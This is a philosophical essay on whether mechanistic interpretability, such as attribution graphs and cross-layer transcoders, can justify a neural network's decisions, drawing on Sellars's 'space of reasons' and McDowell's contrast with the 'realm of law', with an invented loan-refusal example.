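# The space of reasons, the realm of law, and whether a neural network's mechanism can justify its decisions

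## What a circuit account says and what a justification says

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars coined the phrase "space of reasons" in 1956 for the order of justifying, and being able to justify, what one says. He held that placing a belief in that order is different from describing it or listing its causes. John McDowell and Robert Brandom developed the idea in separate directions. McDowell contrasted the space of reasons with the "realm of law", his phrase for the kind of understanding we get by explaining things through natural laws. All three wrote about people, but their distinction also bears on artificial neural networks, because researchers can now partly trace how such a network arrives at a particular output. These networks are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following steps written by a programmer. If someone knew exactly how a network reached a decision,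 would that knowledge include anything that justifies it?

Part of the difficulty lies in the word "reason", which English uses for several different things.

### Three kinds of reason

Suppose a teacher grading her fortieth essay at midnight gives it a low mark because she thinks the student copied a paragraph from a website. The student copied nothing, but the essay answers a different question from the one she set, and she didn't notice.

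The essay's failure to address the question is a justifying reason for the low mark, because it counts in favour of the mark whether or not anyone acted on it. The supposed copying is the teacher's motivating reason, the consideration she acted on. Her tiredness is only an explanatory reason. It helps to explain the mark, since she would have checked the website had she been fresh, but it doesn't justify the mark, and she would never have thought of it as a reason for giving it.

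The classification follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), which uses "normative" for reasons that justify. The entry illustrates the difference between motivating and explanatory reasons with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he thinks she is unfaithful. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, but the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Othello deliberates about Desdemona, not about his own beliefs, and for this and other reasons most philosophers of action now reject the view that motivating reasons are mental states. A description of what goes on inside an agent therefore primarily supplies explanatory reasons.

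A single fact can still play more than one of these roles. For example, the fact that a sugar tax will reduce child obesity may be both a good reason for a finance minister to introduce the tax and her reason for introducing it. So we can't conclude from the distinction alone that a causal account of a decision can never mention something that also justifies it.

Writers on neural networks move between these senses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, place the reason for a model's prediction in its internal mechanisms, which is the explanatory sense. They add that researchers in the field should accept a model's outputs because of the content of such explanations, and not merely because the model has a good track record. This second claim is about what entitles a person to believe something, and it needs a separate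 argument.

### Features, circuits and attribution graphs

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, then passes them through layers of simple units called neurons. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers it receives and passes the results to the next, until the last layer produces an output. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Most current language models are transformers, which use two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, while multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, process the information at each position separately.

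Anyone who has the model can read all of these numbers, but they explain very little. Single neurons also explain little, because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The usual conjecture is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that they can identify and label, such as one that responds to mentions of debt.

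The term is ambiguous. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, resolve the ambiguity by separating a representation's vehicle, the internal pattern, from its content, the thing in the world that the pattern represents. The vehicle of a "debt" feature is a pattern of numbers, and its content is debt. Causal relations hold between vehicles, but a lender who defends refusing a loan talks about debt.

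A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Some papers define it more strictly. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), for example, reserves the word for a part of the network that implements an algorithm a human can understand. An attribution graph is a diagram, for one input, of which features influenced which others and the output, and by how much. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known method for making one.

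They begin by building a more readable substitute for part of the model. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the model's MLP layers compute, under a penalty that keeps nearly all of its features silent at any moment. Write $x^{\ell}$ for the model's internal state at layer $\ell$. The transcoder computes feature activations $a^{\ell}$ from it, and then an approximation $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ of the MLP's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

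$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero, and the matrices $W$ are the transcoder's learned weights. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When the transcoder replaced the MLPs, the resulting model produced the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases.

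Matching the original model's output half the time is not enough to explain a particular output. For the prompt under study, the researchers add back the exact difference between the substitute and the original at every layer and position, and fix the attention patterns at the original model's values. The patched substitute then matches the original perfectly, but only on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same technique, also notes this limit.

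The graph is a map of this patched substitute. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the discrepancies and the candidate outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

that is, how active the source is, multiplied by how strongly it connects to the target. Because the researchers have frozen everything that would make the relation non-linear, the edges coming into a feature add up to its activity before the threshold applies.

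Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes whatever has little influence on the output. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the share of behaviour the graph explains by 20%. People then sort the remaining features into labelled groups by hand. The discrepancies stay in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no incoming edges and no label. Sometimes they dominate the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the refusal of a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace the refusal to its source.

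The substitute might work differently from the original, so the last step is to intervene on the original. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59, and the graph shows parallel paths to that answer. One path determines the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others determine the rough size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model confidently answered 98. The rough size was still right, but the last digit was wrong, much as one would expect from the graph. Across many features, the influence assigned to a feature in the graphs correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching it off. Predictions were fairly good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers after it.

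Because the first graphs froze attention, they showed what information moved between positions but not why the model attended where it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly filled this gap four months later. Given a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the original graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, which was accurate but didn't explain why the model chose that option. The revised method breaks each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, and it revealed a feature, labelled "correct answer", that was active on 1945. The researchers then suppressed that feature on 1945 and injected it into the wrong options to see whether the model's choice would follow. The feature can therefore be active on an incorrect answer, despite its label.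 Its activity helps explain why the model picked 1945, but 1945 is correct because the war ended that year.

Work in 2026 has mostly concerned which parts should serve as nodes. The OpenMOSS group has added readable attention components, and Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, now generates such graphs for a small open model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) changes how a transcoder distributes its active features among layers. With this change, the fraction of influence that reaches the output without passing through an error node is 0.04 higher than with a fixed allowance for each layer. Others doubt that transcoders are worth using. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are essentially ordinary neurons, and *ADAG* (2026) builds its graphs directly from neurons, then groups and describes them automatically. Ameisen and colleagues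 had found neurons clearly worse on their own measures, so the question remains open. All these methods show how much each internal part contributed to one output.

### A refused loan

An invented case will make the question concrete. A bank uses a language model to screen loan applications, and for one applicant the model outputs "refuse". Researchers draw the attribution graph, group its features, and find these contributions to the margin by which "refuse" beat "approve":

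| Source | Contribution towards "refuse" |
|---|---|
| Missed payments | +1.8 |
| Debt ratio (debts relative to income) | +1.1 |
| Postcode | +0.9 |
| Income | −0.7 |
| Unexplained error | +0.4 |
| Total | +3.5 |

The margin is measured in the model's raw scores, before it converts them into probabilities. If the two words are the only options, a margin of 3.5 means odds of about 33 to 1 ($e^{3.5}$) for "refuse".

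If the bank shows her the table, the applicant learns more than most people who are refused a loan. She learns that her income counted in her favour and that her postcode supplied about a quarter of the total. She does not learn what to change. Subtracting the postcode's 0.9 leaves 2.6, which is still a refusal, but the graph holds only for this application, and a form with a different postcode might activate different features throughout. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* discusses a separate family of methods for finding which changes to the input would have produced the outcome a person wanted.

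She can accept every figure and still object to the refusal. She might say that she missed the payments because the bank's own system failed to collect them. She might say that a lender shouldn't consider her postcode at all, which is a different objection from saying that 0.9 was too high. Or she might say that two late payments four years ago should not outweigh a steady income now. The 1.8 measures how far the missed payments pushed the score, not how much they ought to count. The contributions in the table add up because the method freezes whatever would stop them from adding up, but reasons may not combine that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes claims that they combine in other ways, that their strength shifts with context, and that some moral reasons "silence" their competitors instead of outweighing them.

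The bank might reply that people who have missed payments default more often, and that a lender may refuse those who are likely to default. That is an attempt at a justification, perhaps a good one, but neither claim appears in the table. Väyrynen argues in *Normative Explanation and Justification* that a correct and complete explanation of why something is wrong, good or unfair must cite something that at least partly justifies acting or feeling a certain way about it. An attribution graph doesn't have to meet this condition, and would be just as good a graph if it correctly recorded that the typeface of the form contributed the whole 3.5.

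Real graphs have faults, but from here on the loan case is assumed to have none. Ameisen and colleagues admit to mislabelling features even in arithmetic, where they mistook a feature that responds to the pair 6 and 9 for one that responds to any sum ending in 5. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts, so accuracy has to mean accuracy at a chosen level of detail. For the loan case, the assumption is that the labels are right at the level of the table and that the graph has what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps of an explanation to match the network's intermediate states as well as its output. The unexplained 0.4 can stay, since a better tool would only replace it with more labelled rows. Without this assumption, one could blame any failure to justify the refusal on bad measurement.

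Normativists and naturalists can both grant the assumption and agree on every number. Normativists hold that justification can be neither reduced to causal description nor replaced by it, so the applicant's question remains open however much the table records. Naturalists hold that justification is part of the world that natural science describes, so a suitably extended causal account can cover it. Philosophers divide in a similar way over reasons in general. Some, including T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit, hold that the idea of a reason cannot be analysed in simpler terms. Others analyse it, for instance by saying that a fact is a reason for someone to act if it helps to explain why the act would achieve something she desires. A naturalist could use that analysis to argue that the link between missed payments and default is a reason for the bank to refuse, because it explains how refusing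 serves the bank's ends, and that an investigator could establish all of this by observation. A normativist will answer that the applicant asked whether the refusal was justified, not whether it served the bank's ends.

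## Sellars on knowledge and empirical description

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, which began as three lectures in London in March 1956, Sellars finds a gap between describing a state empirically and calling it knowledge, like the gap between the loan table and a justification of the refusal. In the essay's best-known sentence (§36), he writes that when we call someone's state knowledge, we are not describing it empirically; "we are placing it in the logical space of reasons".

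Suppose a station clerk tells a passenger that the last train has gone. We are describing the clerk when we report that he glanced at the clock, spoke in a steady voice and would have said the same to anyone who asked. If we add that he knows the train has gone, we credit him with a right to say so. The passenger may rely on him and may also ask how he knows.

### Epistemic facts and the naturalistic fallacy

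Sellars had made a more general version of the claim in §5. Epistemic facts, such as the fact that the clerk knows something, can't be analysed "without remainder" into non-epistemic facts about behaviour or private experience, no matter how many statements we add about what the person would do in other circumstances. Sellars calls the attempt a radical mistake, of the same kind as the "naturalistic fallacy" in ethics.

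That phrase comes from the English philosopher G. E. Moore, who used it in 1903 for the mistake of defining "good" in terms of some other property, such as being pleasant. If "good" simply meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasant things are good would amount to asking whether pleasant things are pleasant. But people can argue about the first question, so Moore concluded that this definition fails and that any similar one would fail for the same reason. We can apply the same test to a definition of the clerk's knowing that the train has gone as a disposition to say so when, and only when, it has gone. A passenger can grant that the clerk has this disposition and still ask whether he has any grounds for what he says.

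The comparison has a well-known weakness as an argument. An open question may show that two expressions differ in meaning without showing that they stand for different things. For example, people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. But Sellars doesn't rely much on the comparison at this point. He says in §5 that he won't press it yet and will return to it, so the case for it has to come from his later discussion of observation.

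McDowell (2018), in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, points out that Sellars still speaks of epistemic *facts*, and so doesn't carry over the sharp separation between descriptions and evaluations found in some versions of the charge against ethical naturalists. McDowell finds the phrase "empirical description" infelicitous for the same reason. We often learn from experience that someone knows something, and it's hard to see why saying so shouldn't count as describing her. On this reading, Sellars can allow that an investigator might discover that the loan refusal was unjustified, but he denies that she could get this result just by analysing facts of the kind that the table records.

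McDowell also notes that Sellars uses the word "epistemic" broadly, applying it to an object's looking red to someone and even to thinking of a celestial city, though neither is a case of knowing. The word seems to cover any state that is about something, so it matters what a feature's label means. If "missed payments" means only that a pattern becomes active when the form mentions missed payments, the label belongs to a causal description. If it means that the network is thinking about missed payments, then by Sellars's standard the researcher has already placed the network in the space of reasons.

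### The dilemma about the given

In the essay, Sellars mainly argues against the old idea that knowledge must start from something we know without any further support. The idea is appealing because of a regress. If I justify one belief by citing another, someone can ask what justifies the second, and so on, and it seems that the questions must stop somewhere. Empiricists have usually looked for the stopping point in sensory experience. Sellars calls whatever is supposed to have this role "the given", and he thinks that nothing can have it.

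The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* sets out two demands that a state must meet to count as given. It must be knowledge independently of its relations to other knowledge, and it must be able to support other beliefs. Sellars tests these demands on sense data, the patches of colour and other items that many early twentieth-century philosophers thought we are directly aware of in perception. On this theory, when a tomato looks red to me, I sense a red patch, even if the tomato isn't red or isn't there.

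Either I sense the patch itself, or I sense *that* the patch is red. A patch is neither true nor false, so nothing follows from it, and it can't serve as a premise for anything. Sensing it might be a cause of my knowing something about tomatoes, and perhaps even a necessary condition, but it couldn't be the knowledge on which the rest depends. If instead I sense that the patch is red, I have something with propositional form, meaning that it can be true or false and can support other beliefs. But I have also classified the patch as red, and most empiricists agree that people have to learn to classify things. Sellars puts the difficulty as three claims that can't all be true:

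- Someone who senses a red patch thereby knows, without inference, that it is red.
- The ability to sense patches is unlearned.
- The ability to know that something is thus-and-so is learned.

A theorist who drops the first claim can no longer treat sensing as a form of knowledge. One who drops the second loses the intended resemblance between sense data and itches and tickles, which newborns feel without training. One who drops the third rejects what empiricists have generally said about concepts.

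Sellars still has to show that a state with propositional form always depends on other knowledge. He argues for this by examining particular candidates, but he has no complete list of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the argument as a serious challenge that shifts the burden of proof to defenders of the given, rather than as a refutation, which seems fair.

Sensations can still cause beliefs under this dilemma. In §7 Sellars argues that the concept of a sense datum mixes two ideas. One is the scientific idea of an inner state that red objects usually produce and that helps explain why things can look red when they aren't. The other is the idea of knowledge that serves as evidence for everything else. Sellars accepts the first idea but objects that philosophers mistook a cause of belief for evidence. Someone could make the same mistake about a neural network,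 because a pattern of numbers can cause the output "refuse" without being a premise from which anything follows. The claim that the applicant missed two payments is a premise, but the applicant can dispute it.

### Reporting that something is green

If experience doesn't supply ready-made knowledge, Sellars needs another account of what gives authority to an observation report such as "This is green". He rejects the suggestion that the authority comes from the speaker following the rules for using the words, because it would bring back the given. Following a rule has to involve more than conforming to a regularity, since thunder regularly comes after lightning without following a rule. On this suggestion, a speaker follows the rule for "green" because she is aware that the thing is green, and that awareness would need its own authority before she said anything.

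Sellars then considers a causal account, on which "This is green" expresses knowledge whenever it comes from an acquired tendency to say those words if and only if one is looking at a green object in standard conditions. H. H. Price had criticised something like this as the "thermometer view". A thermometer responds dependably to its surroundings, but nobody thinks it knows the temperature. In later discussions, Brandom's favourite example is a parrot trained to squawk the right word.

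In an invented case, a dyer keeps a colour meter, a parrot and an assistant. When shown green cloth in daylight, the meter displays "green", and the parrot and the assistant each say "This is green". Each is right 99 times in 100. Sellars sets two requirements for a report that expresses knowledge. The first is that the report must have authority, and all three reports meet it. On the causal account, Sellars thinks this authority could only be the fact that someone can infer from the report that a green object is present. The dyer knows their records, and so can make this inference from any of the three reports.

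According to Sellars, the second hurdle is the decisive one. The report's authority must "in some sense be recognized by the person whose report it is". The assistant has to know that when she says "This is green" in good light, there is generally something green in front of her. To know this, she needs the concept of green, the concept of saying "This is green", and some idea of which conditions are standard for telling colours, all of which the parrot and the meter lack.

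The difference between the assistant and the meter shows when the dyer wants to know the colour of a bolt of cloth under an orange street lamp. The assistant can say that it looks brown, but that nobody can tell colours in that light. An engineer could add a second sensor that blanks the meter's display whenever the light is orange, so that the meter gives no report exactly when she gives none. Sellars would presumably answer that the engineer has made a better thermometer. The extra sensor adds one more conditional to the description of what the device does, and §5 was meant to cover any number of those. The assistant withholds her report because she takes the light to be a reason not to trust it.

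She relies on a causal fact, that her saying "green" is a reliable symptom of green things. This is a generalisation about a person and her surroundings, which someone else could establish by watching her, yet she can offer it in defence of what she says. In a later lecture, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Sellars spells out the reasoning for a man who sees an apple. The man's first premise is that he has just said, thinking out loud, that there is a red apple here. Nothing suggests that conditions are abnormal, so he has good reason to believe that there is one in front of him.

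Sellars's distinction therefore allows us to cite causal facts in a justification. A bank officer who knows that the model's refusals reliably pick out people who would default may cite that as a reason for refusing a loan, though that reason may not be good enough. But Sellars denies that the regularity is a justification before anyone uses it as a reason.

### Objections to the second hurdle

Sellars anticipated one objection himself. If I can't know by looking that something is green unless I know that my reports are reliable, it seems that nobody could ever make a first observation. I presumably learned that my reports are reliable by observing particular cases, and each of those observations would have required me to know this already.

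Sellars replies in §37 that the requirement applies only to what a person knows now. A boy might say "green" when he looks at grass, before he has any notion of standard conditions. By Sellars's standard he isn't yet expressing knowledge, although his words sound just like those of someone who is. Years later he remembers that the grass was green and that he called it green, and he can use this memory as evidence that he identifies colours well. The regress stops because he must know now that these things happened but needn't have known it at the time.

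This answer stops a regress that runs back in time, but the reasoning may still be circular. The boy's memories support his belief that he is reliable, and they count as knowledge partly because he is reliable, about the past as well as about colours. Sellars thinks knowledge can rest on other knowledge in two ways. General claims rest on observations as conclusions rest on evidence, while observations depend on general knowledge in a different way. He rejects the pictures of knowledge as resting on a foundation and as a serpent with its tail in its mouth. Empirical knowledge is rational, he says, because it corrects itself and "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once". That is plausible for a speaker who already has many beliefs to check against one another. For the beginner, Sellars relies on training. Children pick up separate habits of response, and once they have enough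 of these, suitably connected, we become entitled to call some of their responses knowledge. McDowell would shorten the argument, since he thinks confidence in one's own reliability does not need inductive evidence.

Many people find the requirement too intellectual. Few of us have ever thought of our utterances as symptoms of anything, and we still know that grass is green. Brandom's sharper complaint is that if the assistant has to argue from her own reliability to the colour of the cloth, she has inferred the colour, and her report was supposed to be an observation. At best she could cite her reliability afterwards. Brandom thinks even this is unnecessary, because it is enough if someone else can cite it for her.

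McDowell answers with Sellars's two kinds of dependence. Someone who says "This is a good light for telling the colours of things by looking" has defended her claim about the cloth, but she hasn't deduced the colour from the light. Her knowledge that she can tell green things by looking supports her report in the same way. She depends on it and can mention it if challenged, but she didn't infer her belief from it. This reading fits the text better than Brandom's, because in §32 Sellars explicitly rejects the assumption that knowledge must be inferential if it presupposes other knowledge. It also makes the requirement less demanding, since the assistant can meet it without rehearsing an argument.

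A more serious challenge comes from externalism, the view that a belief can be knowledge because it came from a reliable process, even if the believer has no idea that the process is reliable. If externalists are right about observation, it may be possible to describe at least one kind of epistemic fact in terms of causes and frequencies, which would cast doubt on §5. Sellars's defence of the second hurdle is rather brief. He says that unless the making of a statement is connected with its authority, the statement may express conviction but hardly knowledge. An externalist can reply that he has confused having knowledge with being able to defend it.

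Even so, dropping the second hurdle wouldn't necessarily make an observer equivalent to a thermometer. In *Overcoming a Dualism of Concepts and Causes*, Brandom takes observation to combine reliable responses with an ability to make moves in "the game of giving and asking for reasons". The parrot lacks this ability because it can't use "This is green" as a reason for anything, or see that it rules out "This is red". Someone with the ability may know the colour without knowing how reliable she is, but others must still treat her reliability as a reason for believing her. If Brandom's account holds up, §36 could therefore survive without the second hurdle.

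Triplett and deVries (2007) debate the case of small children in their dialogue *Does Observational Knowledge Require Metaknowledge?* Triplett, a foundationalist, argues that Sellars requires too much for knowledge because he implausibly denies that young children know things by looking. DeVries defends Sellars, and the two go through findings from developmental psychology on what young children can do. Such findings could show that children understand more about the conditions of seeing than Triplett allows. They couldn't settle whether a child who understands none of this should count as knowing that the ball is green, because that depends on what we take knowledge to be.

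Animals raise the same difficulty, and Sellars changed his mind about them. In 1956 he held that all awareness of sorts, resemblances and facts is "a linguistic affair", which seems to leave animals with very little awareness. Later, in "Mental Events", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he allowed that animals represent objects as having certain characters and make simple inferences, such as from smoke to nearby fire. He still thought that only people represent the general principle that where there's smoke there's fire, since this takes symbols for "all" and "if". McDowell goes further and is willing to speak of animal knowledge. An animal that runs from a predator responds to something that is in fact a reason for running, but it can't step back and ask whether the predator gives it reason to run. McDowell thinks that only speakers of a language can do this, and he reserves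 the space of reasons in the strict sense for them. The word "knowledge" then covers two related things, and Sellars's claim is about only one of them. This concedes a good deal to the critic, but it doesn't affect the kind of knowledge that people claim when they expect others to take their word for something.

### Science as the measure

In §41, a few pages after the passage on the space of reasons, Sellars writes that in describing and explaining the world, "science is the measure of all things". Speaking as a philosopher, he is prepared to say that the common-sense world of coloured objects in space and time is unreal, because physics will eventually replace the whole framework in which we talk about them. The green things of §§32–38 belong to that framework. Anyone who goes on using it would still be wrong to say that grass isn't green, but the framework doesn't give the final account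 of what there is.

Strictly, §36 and §41 don't conflict. In §41 Sellars makes science the measure in describing and explaining, and in §36 he says that to call something knowledge is not to describe it empirically. De Vries (2017), in *Sellars, Wilfrid Stalker (1912–89)*, calls him a thoroughgoing naturalist who also held that we can neither reduce normative talk nor do without it. In Sellars's own formula, norms are logically irreducible but causally reducible, so science might explain how people come to have norms without being able to express their content. He hoped for a single view of the world in which science supplied the descriptions and people kept the language they use to hold one another to standards.

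Sellars's followers have found it hard to reconcile §36 with §41. Commentators divide them into "left-wing" and "right-wing" Sellarsians. The usual examples on the left are Richard Rorty, Brandom and McDowell, who start from §36. They hold that questions about justification have their own standards, and that a complete natural science would leave those questions unanswered and still be complete. Philosophers on the right, such as Ruth Millikan and Paul Churchland, start from §41. On their view, if science is the measure of what exists, and knowledge and correctness exist, then science should be able to explain what they are. If it can't, perhaps we should doubt that they exist in the form we imagine.

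Sellars suggested that our concepts of thoughts resemble the concepts of a scientific theory, and Churchland inferred that neuroscience might replace concepts such as belief and desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Sellars was not persuaded. We use these concepts to deliberate and to hold people responsible as well as to predict what they will do, and a better theory of the brain would take over only the predicting. This is a good answer if the other uses are independent of description, which right-wing Sellarsians doubt. Left-wing Sellarsians have a different problem. If placing something among reasons isn't describing it as science does, they need to explain what sort of understanding it gives us, and how creatures who are wholly part of nature come to have it.

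## McDowell on reasons and natural law

In *Mind and World* (1994), John McDowell tries to explain how creatures who are wholly part of nature can understand things through reasons. He starts with perception, where the difficulty is clearest. Biologists can study seeing as they study digestion, but people also cite what they see as a reason for what they believe.

### Excuse and justification

A night watchman might believe that a shed is on fire because he saw flames at the window, or because someone put a drug in his coffee that caused the belief. The drugged watchman has an excuse, because he can't help believing it. But the drug doesn't justify his belief, because it doesn't count in favour of it, even if the shed is burning.

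McDowell argues that many accounts of perception can't explain how seeing flames justifies the watchman's belief. On these accounts, light strikes his eyes, nerves fire and a belief results. If experience only causes beliefs in this way, it can show that he isn't to blame for his belief, but not that he is justified in holding it.

An externalist will object that the drug, unlike eyesight, is unreliable. But if someone gave the watchman the drug whenever the shed was on fire, and never otherwise, his beliefs about the shed would be reliable, and a colleague who knew of the arrangement could depend on them. Some externalists would say that the watchman knows the shed is on fire, but he would still have no reason of his own to believe it.

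McDowell (2000), in *Reason and Nature*, a lecture published with his replies to critics, says his main concern is how our thinking can be about the world at all, not only how it can amount to knowledge. The watchman's belief is about the shed only if the state of the shed can make it correct or incorrect. McDowell thinks we can make sense of this only if what people experience can count for or against what they think. If experience can only excuse beliefs, never justify them, it becomes unclear how anyone could have a belief about a shed, let alone a justified one.

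### Between the given and coherentism

McDowell thinks philosophers have swung between two unsatisfactory answers. Wright (1996), in *Human Nature?*, identifies one of them as a version of Sellars's given. McDowell accepts Sellars's case against the given, and compares a sensation without conceptual content to a dent in a wax tablet. Someone who knows how the dent was made can use facts about it as evidence, but the dent itself isn't a reason for anything.

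Coherentism, at the other end, is the view that only beliefs can justify beliefs. McDowell's main example is the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief". For Davidson, experience causes beliefs but doesn't support them. McDowell objects that our beliefs could then fit together perfectly while the world had no rational bearing on them, like a wheel spinning without friction, and this makes the given look attractive again.

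McDowell traces the seesaw to two assumptions. The first is that thinking about the world must answer to experience. The second is that experience is a natural event, so thinking can't answer to it. If both are true, nobody can think about the world, which is absurd. Davidson rejects only the first, and McDowell rejects only the second. McDowell claims an advantage because he can explain why the assumption he rejects seemed true, while Davidson offers no such explanation. That may make McDowell's view more helpful to a puzzled philosopher, but it doesn't show that Davidson is wrong, since it can be hard to explain why a false assumption seemed true.

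### Concepts in experience

McDowell's solution is that experience already has conceptual content. When the watchman judges that the shed is on fire, he uses the concepts of a shed and of fire. According to McDowell, seeing that the shed is on fire draws on the same concepts, combined in the same way, without the watchman doing anything. In McDowell's terms, judging *exercises* concepts, whereas seeing only *actualises* them. One of his critics in *Reason and Nature* compares this to a martial artist so thoroughly trained that the mere sight of a villain sets off his skills.

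The watchman can decide what to believe, but not how things look to him. If he knows that a film crew is using fake flames tonight, the shed will still look as though it is on fire, but he can decline to believe that it is. The experience therefore isn't a belief, but its content, that the shed is on fire, has propositional form and so can support a judgement. McDowell says that when nothing has gone wrong, the experience makes the fact itself available to the watchman.

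McDowell denies that this is the given under another name. deVries (2011), in *Sellars vs. McDowell on the Structure of Sensory Consciousness*, quotes his reason, that the given would have to be available to someone who had learned nothing and had only natural endowments such as eyesight. Seeing that a shed is on fire, in McDowell's sense, requires having learned what sheds and fires are.

### Reasons, causes and laws

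If an experience is a natural event and also a reason, being natural can't rule out being a reason. McDowell therefore contrasts the space of reasons with the realm of law, rather than with nature. The realm of law is the kind of understanding we get when we show that something is an instance of a natural law. In *Reason and Nature* he adds that an event conforms to a law only under a description. If we describe the watchman's shout of "Fire!" as a vibration in the air, we can use the laws of acoustics to work out how fast it travels. If we describe it as a warning, we understand it through what he saw and what he wanted others to do. A single event can therefore be intelligible in both ways. McDowell thinks the modern mistake was to equate being natural with having a place in the realm of law.

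McDowell contrasts the space of reasons with the realm of law, whereas other philosophers often contrast it with a "space of causes". His complaint that a merely causal push can only excuse may suggest that he shares their contrast, but his wording doesn't support that reading. In the lecture he contrasts reasons with explanation by "lawlike generalizations", and he describes experience in causal terms, as the result of the world's impacts on our senses. In his 2018 essay he argues that experience plays "a more than merely causal role" in observation, which implies that it does play a causal one. *Self-Determining Subjectivity* also reads him as allowing causes in both the space of reasons and the realm of law. He can therefore accept that reasons may be causes, as Davidson held.

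McDowell opposes reasons only to explanation by law, not to causes as such. So "He believes it because he can see the flames" may give both the cause of the watchman's belief and his reason for it. If McDowell had opposed reasons to all causes, then showing that the sight of flames caused the belief would have shown that it wasn't the watchman's reason, which is hard to accept and would contradict McDowell's own account of experience. We therefore can't infer that an explanation fails to justify merely because it is causal. We have to ask whether it shows the belief to be a response to something that supports it, or only an instance of what regularly happens.

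McDowell later decided that he had drawn even this contrast too narrowly. In *Reason and Nature* he admits that explanation by law is a poor fit for much animal behaviour, such as a dog's chasing a squirrel, though the dog isn't responding to reasons in the full sense either. In the 2018 essay he generalizes the correction, treating explanation by law as only a vivid example of understanding something without appealing to reasons. An explanation that cites no law, as perhaps many explanations by mechanism don't, can therefore still lie outside the space of reasons. This makes his position easier to defend but less informative, because it now describes the explanations outside that space only as ones that don't give reasons.

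McDowell leaves open how a person can be free to act on reasons if every human action is also, under some description, the outcome of natural laws. He says the simplest response is to deny that everything falls under law. But he grants that laws probably govern the machinery in us that makes thought possible, so anyone who gives this response would have to say more about how that machinery is related to thought.

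### Bald naturalism and second nature

Some philosophers continue to equate nature with the realm of law and adjust their account of reasons to fit. McDowell calls this "bald naturalism". A bald naturalist may try to reduce the order of reasons by rebuilding our talk of justification from concepts that the natural sciences already use. For instance, she might say that the watchman's justification consists in the fact that his belief was formed in a way that usually produces true beliefs. Or she may try to do without the order of reasons.

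McDowell's reason for doubting that a reduction will work comes from Davidson. We use concepts such as belief and desire mainly to show that what people do makes sense in the light of reasons. The resulting pattern is so unlike those found in physics that we shouldn't expect to express these concepts in any vocabulary with a different purpose. Jerry Fodor, reviewing *Mind and World* for the London Review of Books, replied that nobody has shown that the reductionist programme must fail. He is right, since an unusual pattern may have a reduction that nobody has found yet. But McDowell doesn't claim to have refuted bald naturalism. *World and Subject* quotes him as calling it only "a less satisfying way" of dealing with the puzzle than his own. If McDowell is right, people who respect natural science can reject bald naturalism, but they can't cite him as having proved that justification is irreducible.

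His alternative relies on second nature, an old term for habits and abilities that people acquire through training and that then come naturally to them. As children learn a language, they also learn to ask for reasons, to give them and to change their minds because of them. McDowell uses the German word *Bildung* for this kind of upbringing. He compares its results to the bodily changes of puberty because both are part of normal human maturation. We can therefore regard responsiveness to reasons as natural without explaining it by natural laws or supposing that people can detect reasons in a supernatural realm.

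Four of the Münster contributors to *Reason and Nature* wanted a fuller account of how upbringing connects with processes that fall under natural law. McDowell declines to give one, saying he needs only that there be nothing "spooky" about it. He also concedes that a dog that has learned to roll over on command has a second nature, and that we understand its rolling over in much the same way as we understand its untrained behaviour. So training alone doesn't make an animal responsive to reasons, and the idea of second nature doesn't explain what does. The idea answers the charge that such responsiveness would have to be supernatural, but it offers little help in understanding how responsiveness grows out of ordinary learning.

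### The dispute with Brandom

Brandom shares much of McDowell's view of justification but doubts that experience has any part in it. On his account, the flames affect the watchman's nerves, which cause him to report a fire, and the fact that the shed is on fire makes the report right. Brandom asks why McDowell also insists on an internal experience that both causes and justifies the report.

McDowell replies that the watchman's experience is his having the fact in view, not an internal thing from which he has to work out what is happening outside. Brandom agrees that the fact bears on whether the report is right. But a fire that nobody has noticed bears on beliefs about the shed just as much, and it doesn't give anyone a reason they could act on. McDowell thinks the fact can guide the watchman's own thinking only because the watchman sees it. In his view, Brandom misses this because he assumes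 that whatever happens in a person's mind must happen inside the person.

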